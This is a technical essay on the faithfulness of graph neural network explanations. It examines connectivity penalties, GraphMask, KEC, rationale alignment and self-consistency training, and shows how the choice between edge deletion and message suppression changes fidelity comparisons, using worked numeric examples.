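Equal probabilities don't guarantee connected samples either. The penalty changes the edge probabilities, but PGExplainer still draws each edge independently. If four consecutive edges on the path each have probability 0.9 and all others have probability 0, 17% of the draws are disconnected. With a probability of 0.5 for each of the four edges, 31% are disconnected.

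For touching edges to agree more often within a draw, the penalty would have to be part of the distribution the edges are drawn from. For two touching edges, one could give the outcomes "both" and "neither" a weight of 1 and each of the mixed outcomes a weight of e^−J. With J = 2, the two edges agree in 88% of draws, compared with 50% for independent draws at the same edge probabilities. On a whole graph, turning the weights into probabilities requires summing them over all edge subsets, which the independence assumption was meant to avoid. This change would also only make disconnected draws rarer, and ruling them out takes a hard constraint such as SubgraphX's.

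### The same penalty for every network

The penalty cannot guarantee faithfulness because R(m) depends only on the mask and the graph, not on the trained network. If one network relies on edges 3 to 6 of the path and another relies on the other four edges, any given mask receives the same penalty for both networks. The penalty therefore favours the same masks whether or not the network uses the edges they select.

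A star graph illustrates this because any set of its edges is connected. In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) trained a one-layer GNN to decide whether a star with 6 to 12 leaves has more edges of one given colour than of another. The network classified every example correctly, which requires counting all the edges of both colours, so a faithful mask contains exactly those edges.

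The example is a star with eight edges, of which three have the first colour, two have the second and three are irrelevant. All 28 pairs of edges touch. The correct mask has 5 × 3 = 15 disagreeing pairs, and the maximum is 16. The network still answers "yes" if the mask keeps a single edge of the first colour. The table assumes that the fit term is the same whenever the mask preserves the answer, and uses a size weight of 0.05.

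| Mask | Disagreeing pairs | Size cost | Total at λ = 0.02 | Total at λ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge of the first colour | 7 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| The five relevant edges | 15 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| All eight edges | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

No choice of λ makes the correct mask optimal, because the fit term does not favour it and the penalty raises its loss. A mask with k edges has a loss of 0.05k + λk(8 − k). For positive λ, this loss is lowest at one edge when λ is below 0.05 and at eight edges when λ is above 0.05.

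Schlichtkrull and colleagues found the same shortcut without a shared-node penalty. Erasure search, which looks for the largest set of edges that can be removed without changing the prediction, found only 16.7% of the relevant edges, and GNNExplainer found 16.8%. Every edge they marked was relevant. When the answer is "no", a method can even drop all the edges. Schlichtkrull and colleagues use the term hindsight bias for cases where a search that starts from a known answer finds a smaller set of edges that would also have produced it.

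Schlichtkrull and colleagues' method, GraphMask, addresses the bias by limiting the information available to the explainer. A small classifier decides for each edge in each layer whether to keep the message or replace it with a learned constant. It receives only the message and the states of the two end nodes at that layer, and it uses the same parameters for the whole training set. It therefore cannot determine which colour will win, so it has to keep the edges of both colours. GraphMask found all the relevant edges, and 98.8% of the edges it marked were relevant. When they fitted the choices separately for each example, recall fell to 26.2%.

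The same bias appeared in a network that answers questions by linking mentions of entities across documents. When fitted separately for each example, the method placed only 0.4% of the retained edges in the bottom layer, and GNNExplainer gave that layer 4.3% of its total score. Yet removing the bottom layer's edges cut accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. A shared-node penalty usually acts on an edge mask shared across layers, which cannot represent such a difference between them.

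Molecules with two separate nitro groups are a more familiar case. Luo and colleagues show one in which PGExplainer marks both groups correctly, in experiments that left out the connectivity term. A ring of six carbons with a nitro group at each end has twelve bonds, ignoring the hydrogens. Marking the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds gives four disagreeing pairs, two at each nitrogen. Adding the bonds that link the groups through one side of the ring connects the mask but still gives four disagreeing pairs, so the penalty doesn't reward the connection.

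The penalty rewards leaving out a group. Suppose the network predicts "mutagenic" with probability 0.95 when both nitro groups are present and 0.88 when only one is. With a size weight of 0.02, the best mask marks both groups for λ below about 0.02. Above that it marks only one, and from about 0.06 it marks the whole molecule. At λ = 0.03, losing a group raises F by 0.04, well within the bound of 0.12. A reader would see one nitro group marked and have no sign that the network also used the other.

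### The case for the penalty as a prior

A defender of the penalty can accept all this and reply that no regulariser, including the size term, depends on the network. Minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable mask under a prior proportional to exp(−λR), with the fit term as the evidence, and priors are useful when the evidence is weak. Luo and colleagues' premise that decisive motifs are often connected is such a prior.

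The penalty can make an explanation more faithful when the network relies on a compact motif. In the house benchmarks, a five-node house has six edges, and a seventh attaches it to the rest of the graph. If the seventh edge meets a bottom corner, the correct mask has two disagreeing pairs. Omitting a roof edge raises that to five. Suppose the network relies slightly on that roof edge, so omitting it adds 0.03 to the fit term but cuts the size term by 0.05. Without the penalty, the explainer drops the edge even though the network used it, but any λ above 0.007 restores it.

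Now suppose the network ignores that roof edge and uses only the other five. The penalty restores the edge here too, once λ exceeds 0.017. At λ = 0.02 the explainer returns a complete house for both networks, and both explanations would agree perfectly with the annotated motif. But the second network's roof edge comes from the prior, so the explanations can't be used to tell a network that learned the house from one that learned most of it.

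The reply therefore depends on the evidence for its premise that the network relies on a connected motif with few edges leaving it. The dataset can show that a motif determines the label, but not whether the network uses the whole motif, which the explanation was supposed to establish. The network might instead use a shortcut or count scattered edges. Using the prior to break near-ties is defensible when there is separate evidence for the premise. Without that evidence, the prior favours the explanation its user already expected.

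### Guarantees that depend on the network

Other guarantees do involve the trained network, and their assumptions show what that takes. Agarwal and colleagues derive an upper bound on unfaithfulness, meaning the average distance between full and masked outputs in their definition of faithfulness. For an edge mask the bound is

γ × (1 + |K|)/|K| × ‖Δ‖

where K again contains the node and its altered copies, and Δ is the difference that removing the unmarked edges makes to what the node receives from its neighbours. The factor γ multiplies the norms of the network's weight matrices by the Lipschitz constants of its activation functions. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a difference between two inputs.

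The proof bounds how much each step of the network can increase the difference Δ. The weights on incoming messages multiply its size by at most their norm, the activation function by at most its Lipschitz constant, and so on to the output probabilities. The softplus activation used in the proof has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and with two classes the final softmax multiplies the difference by at most 0.5. If the message weights have norm 1.5, the other weight matrix has norm 2, and ‖Δ‖ is 0.1, the outputs differ by at most 0.5 × 2 × 1 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. With three such message-passing layers instead of one, the bound would be 0.34. Two sets of class probabilities are never more than 1.41 apart, so the bound is uninformative once it exceeds that, as it soon does for deep networks with large weights.

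For edge masks, the proof assumes that the copies differ from the original only at the node, which makes Δ the same for all of them. Rewiring the node's edges, which Agarwal and colleagues also allow, can violate this assumption. Their extension to several layers adds more weight norms as factors but keeps a single Δ, even though an edge mask removes messages in every layer.

The proof of the version for node features has a gap. At one step, it bounds the sum of the norms of several vectors from above by the norm of their sum, but the triangle inequality gives the reverse. For example, if an ignored feature is 0.1 in one copy and −0.1 in another, the sum of the norms is 0.2 and the norm of the sum is 0. Adding the average size of the noise in the ignored features to the bound would repair the step.

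In their experiments, the bound held for all nine methods on a graph of German credit applicants, and ranking the methods by the bound gave roughly the same order as ranking them by measured unfaithfulness (correlation 0.72). But a low score doesn't show that a method chose its edges well, since random edges often score as well as an explainer's. GraphMask was very accurate on the coloured stars, but it scored worse than random edges on ogbn-arxiv, a large citation network (0.586 against 0.431). The experiment kept the top quarter of edges for every method, which may have put GraphMask at a disadvantage because it has its own way of selecting which edges to keep. Both the bound and the measured score are zero for a mask that keeps every edge, so neither can replace a check on the mask's size.

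Wang and colleagues go further and optimise faithfulness directly. Their method, KEC, approximates the network with a simpler function p and reads the importance of each edge from p's gradient. They call p faithful if it changes as the network F does when the graph changes:

unfaithfulness = E[(change in p − change in F)²]

(F here is the network's output for the predicted class, before conversion to a probability.) The average runs over random changes to the node features X and the adjacency matrix A, drawn from a neighbourhood that the user chooses. For a network with M layers,

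p(X, A) = Σ N(Aᵏ) X wₖ, for k = 1 to M

evaluated at the node to explain. Here N normalises the matrix, and wₖ holds the weights to fit. The powers of A let p represent edges that work together. In the five-node graph, the entry of A² for c and e is the product of the weights of c–d and d–e, which is exactly how the signal from e reaches c. Halving both weights reduces the signal by 0.75. A linear function with the correct slope for each edge would predict a reduction of 1.

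Because p is linear in the weights wₖ, minimising the unfaithfulness is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives a system of linear equations, which has one solution if its matrix is invertible. A computer can therefore find KEC's global optimum directly, which it cannot do for a mask explainer. The claim that KEC "provably maximizes faithfulness" holds within this family of functions and for the chosen neighbourhood, if the averages are exact.

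In practice they come from samples, and Wang and colleagues had to discard very small singular values to keep the solution stable. On Cora, when only edge weights changed, KEC's unfaithfulness was 0.0004, compared with 0.0007 for a plain gradient and 0.09 for GNNExplainer's soft mask. When node features and edges changed together, the plain gradient scored 0.02 and KEC 0.10. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having too few samples for Cora's 1,433 node features. On BA-Shapes, a linear approximation matched KEC when edge weights changed gradually and beat it when edges disappeared entirely (0.33 against 0.50).

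They also prove that the unfaithfulness of an explanation consisting of a subgraph is at least the square of the difference between the average changes on the full graph and on the subgraph. In the example with two marked nodes, one path alone is nearly sufficient. But if each edge disappears with probability 0.5, the network's score (the 4h − 2 inside σ) falls by 6 on average with both paths present and by 3 with only one. The unfaithfulness of the one-path explanation is therefore at least 9, no matter how smooth its mask is.

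KEC can return connected explanations without a term that rewards connectedness. In a test on a water treatment plant, attackers falsified the readings of a pressure sensor, and the GNN wrongly raised the alarm at a pump. The strongest influences KEC found ran from the sensor through a second pump to the flagged pump. A chain found this way is evidence about the network, whereas the shape of a chain found with a shared-node penalty may result from the choice of λ.

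The two kinds of guarantee can also be combined. The bound on lost fit holds for any F, so if F measures unfaithfulness, adding a shared-node penalty raises the unfaithfulness of the best explanation by at most λR(m₀). KEC would suit this well because its edge gradients are linear in the weights wₖ. With a squared penalty on differences between touching edges, the problem would remain least squares, and its solution would be a global minimum. Wang and colleagues didn't include such a penalty, so its effect in practice is unknown. The guarantee would still cover only the chosen neighbourhood, and rounding the edge values afterwards would void it as before.

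## Whether steadier explanations are more faithful

Another common argument for a structural penalty is that it makes explanations steadier, so that a second run or a slightly different graph produces much the same mask. Steadiness can be measured without knowing what the network did, which makes it easy to measure but uncertain evidence of faithfulness.

If the five-node graph gains an edge between a and e, c receives a signal by two routes, as it did in the earlier version with two marked nodes. Here the routes run through d and through a. With a size weight of 0.1, a mask with one route has a loss of 0.33 and a mask with both has a loss of 0.40, so the explainer keeps only one. Which one it keeps depends on its random starting values.

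A small shared-node penalty breaks this tie, because the route through d has three disagreeing pairs and the route through a has five. The best mask is now always the route through d, so repeated runs agree, but each still omits two of the four edges that carried the signal. Without the penalty, a user who ran the explainer ten times would probably have seen both routes.

### Same prediction, different reasons

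Both routes in this example contributed to the prediction. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* gives a worse case, from a GNN that classifies the sentiment of sentences represented as graphs of words. One sentence, labelled positive, says a film will win no academy awards but will win some hearts. In one run, GNNExplainer marked "definitely win some hearts". In another, it marked "win academy awards", omitting the negation. Those words alone presumably read as praise, so they preserve the prediction.

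*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) extends that work and identifies two causes of such spurious explanations. First, the masked graph may be unlike anything in the training data, such as a molecule that could not exist, which makes the network's output on it unreliable. Second, the network may reach the same class from the masked graph for a different reason. The fit term detects neither problem because it compares only the final outputs.

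Their remedy is to compare what the network computes along the way. The simplest version adds this term to the explainer's loss, multiplied by a weight λ:

L_align = Σ over layers Σ over nodes ‖h − h′‖²

Here h is a node's representation on the full graph and h′ is its representation on the masked graph. The premise is that if two graphs have similar representations at one layer, the later layers will produce similar outputs for them.

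Plain distance weights every dimension of a representation equally, although some matter more than others. Zhao and colleagues therefore also cluster the representations of many graphs into about 20 groups and describe each representation by its distances to the group centres. A third version converts these distances into probabilities of belonging to each group and compares the probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which reduces the influence of distant groups. A fourth trains a separate network to estimate how much information the two representations share.

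In the two-route example, keeping only one route gives c a representation of 1 instead of 2, so the simplest version of the alignment term, applied to c, adds λ to the loss. Keeping both routes adds nothing. Once λ exceeds about 0.08, the best hard mask keeps both routes, and repeated runs agree because this mask reproduces c's representation. If someone retrained the network to ignore messages from a, the alignment term would no longer penalise leaving out that route, but the shared-node penalty would not change.

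The alignment term is zero for a mask that keeps the whole graph, so it still needs a size term alongside it. Aligning c's representation also could not separate the three masks if the network passed on the largest incoming number instead of the sum, because c would hold 1 with either route or both.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification, which fails for an ordinary trained GNN. They argue that an explanation G′ should maximise the information shared by the graph G, the explanation and the prediction Ŷ, which they expand as

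I(G, G′, Ŷ) = I(G′, Ŷ) + I(G, G′) + H(G′ | G, Ŷ) − H(G′)

The first term is the usual objective, and the second corresponds to alignment. The derivation drops the two entropies on the grounds that they are closely related to the size of the explanation. But the graph determines the prediction, so H(G′ | G, Ŷ) equals H(G′ | G), and the two entropies together equal −I(G, G′). This cancels the alignment term exactly and leaves the usual objective, so the case for alignment rests on experiments.

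### What alignment changed in practice

Zhao and colleagues ran each explainer five times and measured the distance between the resulting sets of six top-ranked edges. The distance appears to count the edges that are in one set but not the other, since it can exceed 1 even for sets of a single edge. Two sets with no edges in common would then be 12 apart. The table shows the results for the version based on group probabilities. Tree-Grid consists of grids attached to a binary tree, and Mutag is the mutagenicity dataset.

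| Dataset and explainer | Distance, original | Distance, aligned | AUC, original | AUC, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer | 4.39 | 2.13 | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Tree-Grid, PGExplainer | 1.38 | 0.13 | 92.7% | 96.4% |
| Mutag, GNNExplainer | 4.78 | 3.85 | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Mutag, PGExplainer | 3.42 | 1.15 | 83.7% | 95.9% |

Steadiness and AUC improved together in all four cases, but neither reliably predicts the other. On Tree-Grid, the original PGExplainer was steadier than the aligned GNNExplainer, at 1.38 against 2.13, with almost the same AUC. AUC also measures only plausibility. Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by removing edges in order of importance on Tree-Grid and the sentiment data. The network's accuracy fell faster when the aligned explanations determined the order, but removing edges can itself produce graphs that the network handles badly.

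In their most informative test, they compared two GNNs trained to recognise which motif (a cycle, house or grid) was attached to a base graph (a tree, ladder or wheel). The first network's training data paired motifs and bases evenly. In the second network's training data, each motif appeared on one particular base 80% of the time, so the network could partly rely on the base. On evenly paired test graphs, the first network was 98.2% accurate and the second 76.5%.

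PGExplainer ranked motif edges about equally high for both networks, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.75. With alignment, the AUC was 0.80 for the first network and 0.27 for the second, where motif edges mostly ranked below the others. The drop for the second network is in the right direction but may be too large. A network that used only the base would correctly classify a third of the evenly paired graphs, so the second network, which correctly classifies 76.5%, must still use the motif substantially. The drop is still better evidence of faithfulness than the distances between runs, because it shows that the explanations changed with what the network had learned.

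### Feeding an explanation back in

Researchers can check how steady a self-explainable GNN's explanations are by running the model on its own explanation and comparing the new mask with the first. In a May 2026 study, Tai and colleagues traced the differences between the two masks to message passing. The first mask changes the messages each node receives, and the model scores edges using node representations, so the scores can change even though the model's parameters do not. In the four models they plotted on BA-2Motifs, a benchmark with planted motifs, the changes were mostly in edges outside the motif.

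Tai and colleagues hypothesise three kinds of edges to explain why only some scores change. Positive-signal edges score high because of something that masking leaves intact, such as features of their end nodes. Negative-signal edges score low for similar reasons. Context-driven edges have no such signal, so their scores depend on the edges around them. The researchers infer these kinds from how scores behave, and acknowledge that they can't identify the kinds from the model's parameters or prove that these differences cause the changes.

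On this account, a size term limits the total of the scores. Suppose a graph has 5 motif edges with scores of 0.95, 10 context-driven edges averaging 0.5 and 10 negative-signal edges at 0.05, for a total of 10.25. Under a limit of 6, the model can keep the motif edges at 0.95 by turning the context-driven edges into negative-signal ones, which lowers the total to 5.75. Under a limit of 5, the motif edges' scores must fall too. This fits the earlier results for SMGNN, whose motif edges became more sensitive to their surroundings under strong size terms.

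Their formal version of the argument adds little to this arithmetic. To stay within the budget with probability q, they allot each context-driven edge its average score plus ½√(q/(1 − q)). At q = 0.8, the added margin is already 1, the highest score an edge can have.

Their remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of each edge in proportion to its instability:

new score = max(0, (1 − η|m₁ − m₂|) m₁)

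Here m₁ and m₂ are the edge's scores in the first and second pass, and η sets the strength. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.90 and then 0.50, while a motif edge scores 0.85 and then 0.83. With η = 1, their new scores are 0.54 and 0.83, so the motif edge now correctly ranks higher. An irrelevant edge that scores 0.90 in both passes keeps that score, so the method cannot detect errors that the model repeats.

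Tai and colleagues tested the remedy on four self-explainable models and four datasets, using GIN, a common GNN architecture. AUC rose in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and the extra pass added only 4% to 6% to the running time. The results for faithfulness were mixed. Their version of Fid− is the share of graphs whose predicted class changes when the model uses only the explanation. Fid− fell from 2.07% to 1.12% for SMGNN on a benchmark of benzene molecules, but rose from 0.37% to 1.22% on the mutagenicity molecules for GAT, whose attention weights serve as the explanation.

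Tai and colleagues attribute the mixed results partly to masked graphs that differ from the training data and to Fid− giving better scores to masks that keep too much. GAT's original masks on the mutagenicity molecules had an average score of 89%. They therefore rely mainly on AUC, arguing that earlier work had checked that the annotations in these datasets match what such models use. Without that check, a higher AUC would show only that the explanations are more plausible.

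A more ambitious approach trains the model to be steady. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, argue that faithfulness is intrinsically tied to reproducing the same explanation on the second pass, so training can optimise faithfulness directly. They reason that an explanation that preserves the evidence behind a decision should lead the model back to the same evidence. But a mask of all 1s leaves the graph unchanged, so it also reproduces itself and has a perfect Fid− for every network.

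In the May 2026 comparison, training GAT for self-consistency on the mutagenicity molecules raised its average edge score to 99.99% and lowered its Fid− to zero, but its AUC dropped from 91.7% to 81.8%. The model was almost perfectly steady because its explanations kept nearly every edge. Adding a size term brought the average score to 9.6%, Fid− to 0.61% and AUC to 98.3%. Self-consistency training can therefore produce useful explanations, but it needs something else, such as a size term, to rule out the trivial solution of keeping every edge.

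### When the graph or the network changes

Steadiness can also mean that similar graphs receive similar explanations. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* found that an attacker could replace 70% of the edges in an explanation by changing only two edges in the graph, while the network's prediction stayed correct. The attacker wasn't allowed to delete the original explanatory edges, so the explainer could still have chosen them. Random noise would probably do less damage than these deliberate attacks.

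However, a changed explanation can be correct. In the original five-node graph, the correct mask is c–d and d–e. Adding the edge a–e keeps the prediction the same but gives the network a second route. An explainer that switches entirely to a–c and a–e omits half of the edges the network now uses. So does one that keeps only c–d and d–e, as an explainer with a small shared-node penalty does. A faithful explanation would include all four edges, so it would score worse on stability than the unchanged one.

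The codes that Azzolin and colleagues describe are an extreme case of misleading stability. In their coloured-node example, the model relies on the counts of blue and red nodes, but removing a few red nodes from a graph with more blue ones leaves the violet node as the explanation. Feeding the explanation back in would expose this code only when the explanation is the violet node. A graph reduced to that node has no blue or red nodes, so the selector would switch to the green node, but it would select the green node again if the graph were reduced to that one.

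Comparing separately trained models might expose such a code, because Azzolin and colleagues show that an equally accurate model can swap the two colours. But disagreement between models is harder to interpret, since two networks may really use different edges. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025), Tai, Zhong and colleagues attribute disagreement between training runs to redundant edges that weak size terms fail to remove. They find that combining the explanations of several models helps, though using five models adds about 400% to the computation. The combined mask may be a better guide to the task, but it doesn't describe any one of the five networks.

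### What disagreement can establish

Disagreement between masks is most informative when only the explainer's random start differs. The network and the graph are then the same, so if two masks differ, at least one is an incomplete or wrong account of what the network used.

The disagreement between runs gives a minimum for their average error. Let T be the set of edges that the network relied on. If the edge sets from two runs are a distance D apart, their distances from T must add up to at least D, so the average run is at least D/2 from T. For GNNExplainer on Mutag, a distance of 4.78 means an average error of at least 2.4 edges, counting both omissions and wrong inclusions. Alignment lowers this minimum to 1.9. For the aligned PGExplainer on Tree-Grid, the minimum is below 0.1, but the actual error could still be large, because agreement between runs sets no upper limit on it.

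The two-route example shows how steadiness can improve while the error stays the same. The network used four edges and each run marks two of them, so every mask has a squared error of 2. Without the penalty, if each route is equally likely, the average mask over many runs gives each of the four edges 0.5. Its squared error is 1, and variance between runs accounts for the other 1. With the penalty, the variance falls to 0 and the error of the average mask rises to 2. In other graphs, the penalty may reduce the variance by more than it increases the error of the average mask, but one cannot tell when this happens by counting how often runs agree.

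It therefore helps to run the explainer several times without the penalty and record how often each edge appears. If the masks differ widely between runs, no single one is safe to present as the explanation. Edges that replace one another between runs may be alternative routes, which a user can check by removing them separately and then together. In the example, removing either route leaves the probability at 0.88, while removing both lowers it to 0.12. Adding the penalty before this check could have hidden the second route.

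## Testing whether a regularised explanation is faithful

Testing whether a shared-node penalty made an explanation more faithful requires comparing two explanations of the same prediction, one fitted with the penalty and one without, because agreement between runs can't settle the question. The tester scores both explanations by how the network's output changes when the marked edges are kept or removed. But "removed" and "faithful" can each be defined in several ways, and the choice of definition can determine which explanation scores higher.

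### The comparison in order

1. Fix the trained network, the graphs and the output to measure. Use the class that the network predicts on the full graph, and keep to that class even if a masked graph gets a different one. Decide in advance between the probability and the logit, the raw score from which the network computes it. In the five-node graph with two marked nodes, cutting one of the two paths lowers the logit from 6 to 2, but the probability only from almost 1 to 0.88.

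2. Fit each explanation twice, at λ = 0 and at the chosen λ, with the same starting values and the same number of steps. GNNExplainer can return different masks from different starts, and an unpaired comparison would mix that variation with the effect of the penalty. Use several starts, and average the paired differences within each graph before averaging over graphs.

3. Compare the masks at equal numbers of edges, by taking the k highest-valued edges from each. The penalty often enlarges a mask, and larger explanations tend to do better on both Fid+ and Fid−. The penalty also pushes touching edges towards equal values, so the cutoff often falls in the middle of a tie. Break ties at random several times, so that the result doesn't depend on the order in which the software lists the edges.

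4. Report sufficiency and necessity over a range of k. If a network relies on one edge of a house, the unpenalised mask may win at k = 1 and the two masks may draw at k = 6, when both contain that edge. A single size would hide this.

5. Repeat everything on several architectures, with several training runs of each. Architectures differ in how they combine messages, so removing the same edge can have different effects.

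In the third step, k should not exceed the number of non-zero values in the sparser of the two masks, because the ranking of edges with zero weight is arbitrary. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found that most of the explainers they tested give a non-zero weight to most edges, but that a few, including SubgraphX, produce masks with many zeros.

In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) compared connected and unconstrained explanations of equal size, though they didn't test the penalty itself. They gave GNNExplainer as many edges as SubgraphX, which returns connected subgraphs, on nine combinations of dataset and network. In seven of them, removing GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted class more often than removing SubgraphX's. On the mutagenicity molecules, the gap was 7.2 percentage points for one architecture, but there was no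 clear difference in the logit or in any measure of sufficiency. The two explainers differ in much more than connectedness, and the researchers don't treat the result as a ranking.

### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

Suppose a node averages three incoming messages, 3, 6 and 9, and gets 6. An explanation marks the first two edges. If a tester deletes those edges and the network averages over the one that remains, the node's value rises to 9. If the tester keeps the edges and only sets their messages to zero, the network still divides by three, and the value falls to 3.

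Di Mauro and colleagues call these two interventions structural deletion and message suppression. The gap between 9 and 3 comes entirely from the surviving message, whose weight is 1 after deletion and 1/3 after suppression, a difference of (1 − 1/3) × 9 = 6. They prove that in the first layer of any network that adds up weighted messages, any difference between the two interventions comes from changed weights on the remaining edges, because the removed edges contribute nothing under either.

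In that layer, removing an edge changes the weights of only those edges that share a node with it. GCN, a widely used architecture, multiplies the message between u and v by 1/√(D(u)D(v)), where D is a node's degree plus one. In the five-node graph, deleting d–e lowers D(d) from 3 to 2, which raises the weight on c–d from 0.29 to 0.35. If the message on d–e is suppressed instead, the weight on c–d stays at 0.29. GATv2, an architecture with attention, divides a fixed total weight among each node's incoming edges, so deleting one edge increases the shares of the others.

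A shared-node penalty ties together the same groups of edges, so it can change how much the choice of intervention matters. In the averaging example, a penalised mask might mark all three edges. No messages then reach the node, and its value falls from 6 to 0 under both interventions (counting an empty average as 0). An unpenalised mask of the same size might mark two of these edges and a third elsewhere. The node's value then rises to 9 under deletion, so the marked edges appear to have been holding it down, but falls to 3 under the other intervention. The penalised mask's advantage therefore depends partly on the intervention, not only on which edges the network used.

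The two interventions give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions. Adding messages of zero must leave the combined message unchanged, which is true of a sum but not of an average. The weight on each remaining message must also not depend on which other edges are present. The proof is by induction over the layers. Both interventions start from the same node features. If the node representations entering a layer are the same under both, then so are the messages on the remaining edges, their weights and the combined message, and therefore the representations leaving the layer.

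GIN adds up its messages without weights and meets both conditions. GCN and GATv2 fail the condition on weights, and averaging fails the condition on zeros. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If a network multiplied each message by the number of incoming edges and then averaged, it would meet neither condition, but the two failures would cancel out. Di Mauro and colleagues also ran untrained networks on a small graph and tried removing every set of edges. The largest gap between the two logits was 0 for GIN, 0.41 for averaging, 0.61 for GCN and 0.72 for GATv2.

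### Crossing the explainer with the test

Explainers also remove edges, at least partially, while they build an explanation. In PyTorch Geometric, GNNExplainer multiplies each message by the mask after the network has computed its weights, which weakens the messages without deleting the edges. A tester who then deletes the marked edges is making a different change from the one the explainer optimised. Di Mauro and colleagues designed an experiment to measure how much this difference matters.

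The researchers used integrated gradients, which places a gate on every edge, opens all the gates gradually from 0 to 1, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each gate along the way. The edge scores sum to the total change in the output. They ranked each graph's edges twice, once with the gate applied before the network computed its weights, so that closing it resembled deletion, and once with the gate applied afterwards, which resembled suppression. They then tested both rankings under both interventions, removing the top 10% to 50% of edges and measuring the area under the curve of the fall in the logit.

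The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets. For each combination of dataset and architecture, the researchers trained ten networks at each depth from two to five layers and explained up to 50 graphs per network. Nine of the 22 combinations used GIN and served as controls. In these, the two interventions agreed to within 0.00001 in the logit, as the proof requires. The researchers dropped two of the other 13 because networks trained on Tox21, a toxicity dataset, barely learned the task, which left eight combinations with GCN and three with GATv2.

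In 10 of the 11 combinations, the deletion-based ranking did better relative to the other ranking when the test also used deletion. In nine, each ranking beat the other when the test used the intervention it was based on. The table shows five combinations, chosen to include the two exceptions. Each number is how far the ranking that matches the test leads the other, so a negative number means the mismatched ranking won.

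| Dataset and architecture | Gradients, tested by deletion | Gradients, tested by suppression | GNNExplainer, tested by deletion | GNNExplainer, tested by suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | −0.14 | −0.71 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | 1.38 | −0.32 |

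The interaction between ranking and test is the sum of the two leads. On Synth-Dist it is clearly positive, even though the suppression-based ranking scored better on both tests. On BA-2Motifs, the interaction for gradients is −0.26, not distinguishable from zero, and ranges from 0.43 in two-layer networks to −0.92 in four-layer networks.

These results come from ranking and removing the two directions of each edge separately. When the researchers treated both directions as one edge, the interaction was positive and each ranking performed best under its own intervention in all 11 combinations. A shared-node penalty normally gives an undirected edge a single value, so the natural test is to remove both directions together.

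The evidence for GNNExplainer is weaker. The researchers built two versions of its mask in the same way, and each outperformed the other under its own intervention in only four of the 11 combinations. They also tested the standard version's ranking under both interventions. Its score differed between them in seven combinations, but not always in the same direction. On BA-2Motifs with GCN, suppression gave the larger score for the logit but the smaller one for the probability. Restarts on the same graph often produced weakly correlated rankings, and a pilot found no reliable convergence even after 1,600 steps. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore call this part of the study exploratory.

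They did not test a shared-node penalty, but their results show that changing the intervention can reverse a comparison between two rankings. A test of the penalty should therefore report results under both deletion and suppression, unless the question determines which to use. Deletion suits questions about a missing relation, such as a molecule without a certain bond, while suppression suits questions about which messages the network relied on. If the penalised mask does better under both, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of intervention. Running the test on a GIN first also checks the code, because deletion and suppression must give equal results there.

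### Graphs unlike the training data

Removing edges can also mislead because it produces graphs unlike any in the training data. If an explanation consists of one nitro group, a sufficiency test gives the network only that group's two bonds instead of the whole molecule. Amara and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise toxic molecules represented such explanations more like non-toxic molecules. On handwritten digits converted into graphs, a mask that marked everything except the annotated edges got the best sufficiency score.

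Amara and colleagues note that strictly deleting everything outside the explanation penalises disconnected explanations, because messages can't pass between the pieces. A structurally regularised mask may therefore get a better Fid− score only because it is connected.

GInX-Eval deletes the top 10% of each explanation's ranked edges from all training and test graphs, fine-tunes the network on what is left, and measures its accuracy, then repeats this for larger shares. On a benchmark with house and grid motifs planted in the graphs, accuracy without fine-tuning fell even when the procedure removed uninformative edges first. With fine-tuning, accuracy stayed level while the procedure removed those edges and fell sharply once the motif edges were gone.

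However, the fine-tuned network is not the one that made the prediction. If one of two equivalent paths is removed from every graph, the network can learn to use the other, so accuracy may not fall even if the original network used both. On the mutagenicity molecules, accuracy was still 85% after half the edges were removed at random. GInX-Eval therefore measures whether the remaining edges can replace the removed ones, which tells us more about the dataset than about the original network.

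Retraining can also introduce a new shortcut. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, cite evidence that in a similar procedure for images, the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. The same could happen with graphs if a penalised explainer removed a compact group of edges from graphs in one class and scattered edges from graphs in the other.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* leaves the network unchanged and removes less of each graph, so the altered graphs stay close to the originals. To measure necessity, it deletes each edge of the explanation with a small probability (0.1 in the experiments) and averages the fall in the output over 50 samples. To measure sufficiency, it keeps the whole explanation and deletes each of the other edges with the same probability. In the necessity test, a house-shaped explanation with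 six edges loses none of them in 53% of the samples, so the score is noisy when there are few samples.

The researchers tested these scores on planted motifs after removing some motif edges and adding other edges. Fid+ should fall as the number of wrong edges rises, so the ideal correlation between the two is −1. For a GCN on a benchmark of rings attached to trees, the correlation was 0.23 for the ordinary Fid+ and −0.99 for the robust version. Across four datasets and two architectures, the correlation had the wrong sign in four of eight cases for the ordinary score and in one for the robust version, a GIN on Tree-Grid. The researchers suggest that this network generalised poorly.

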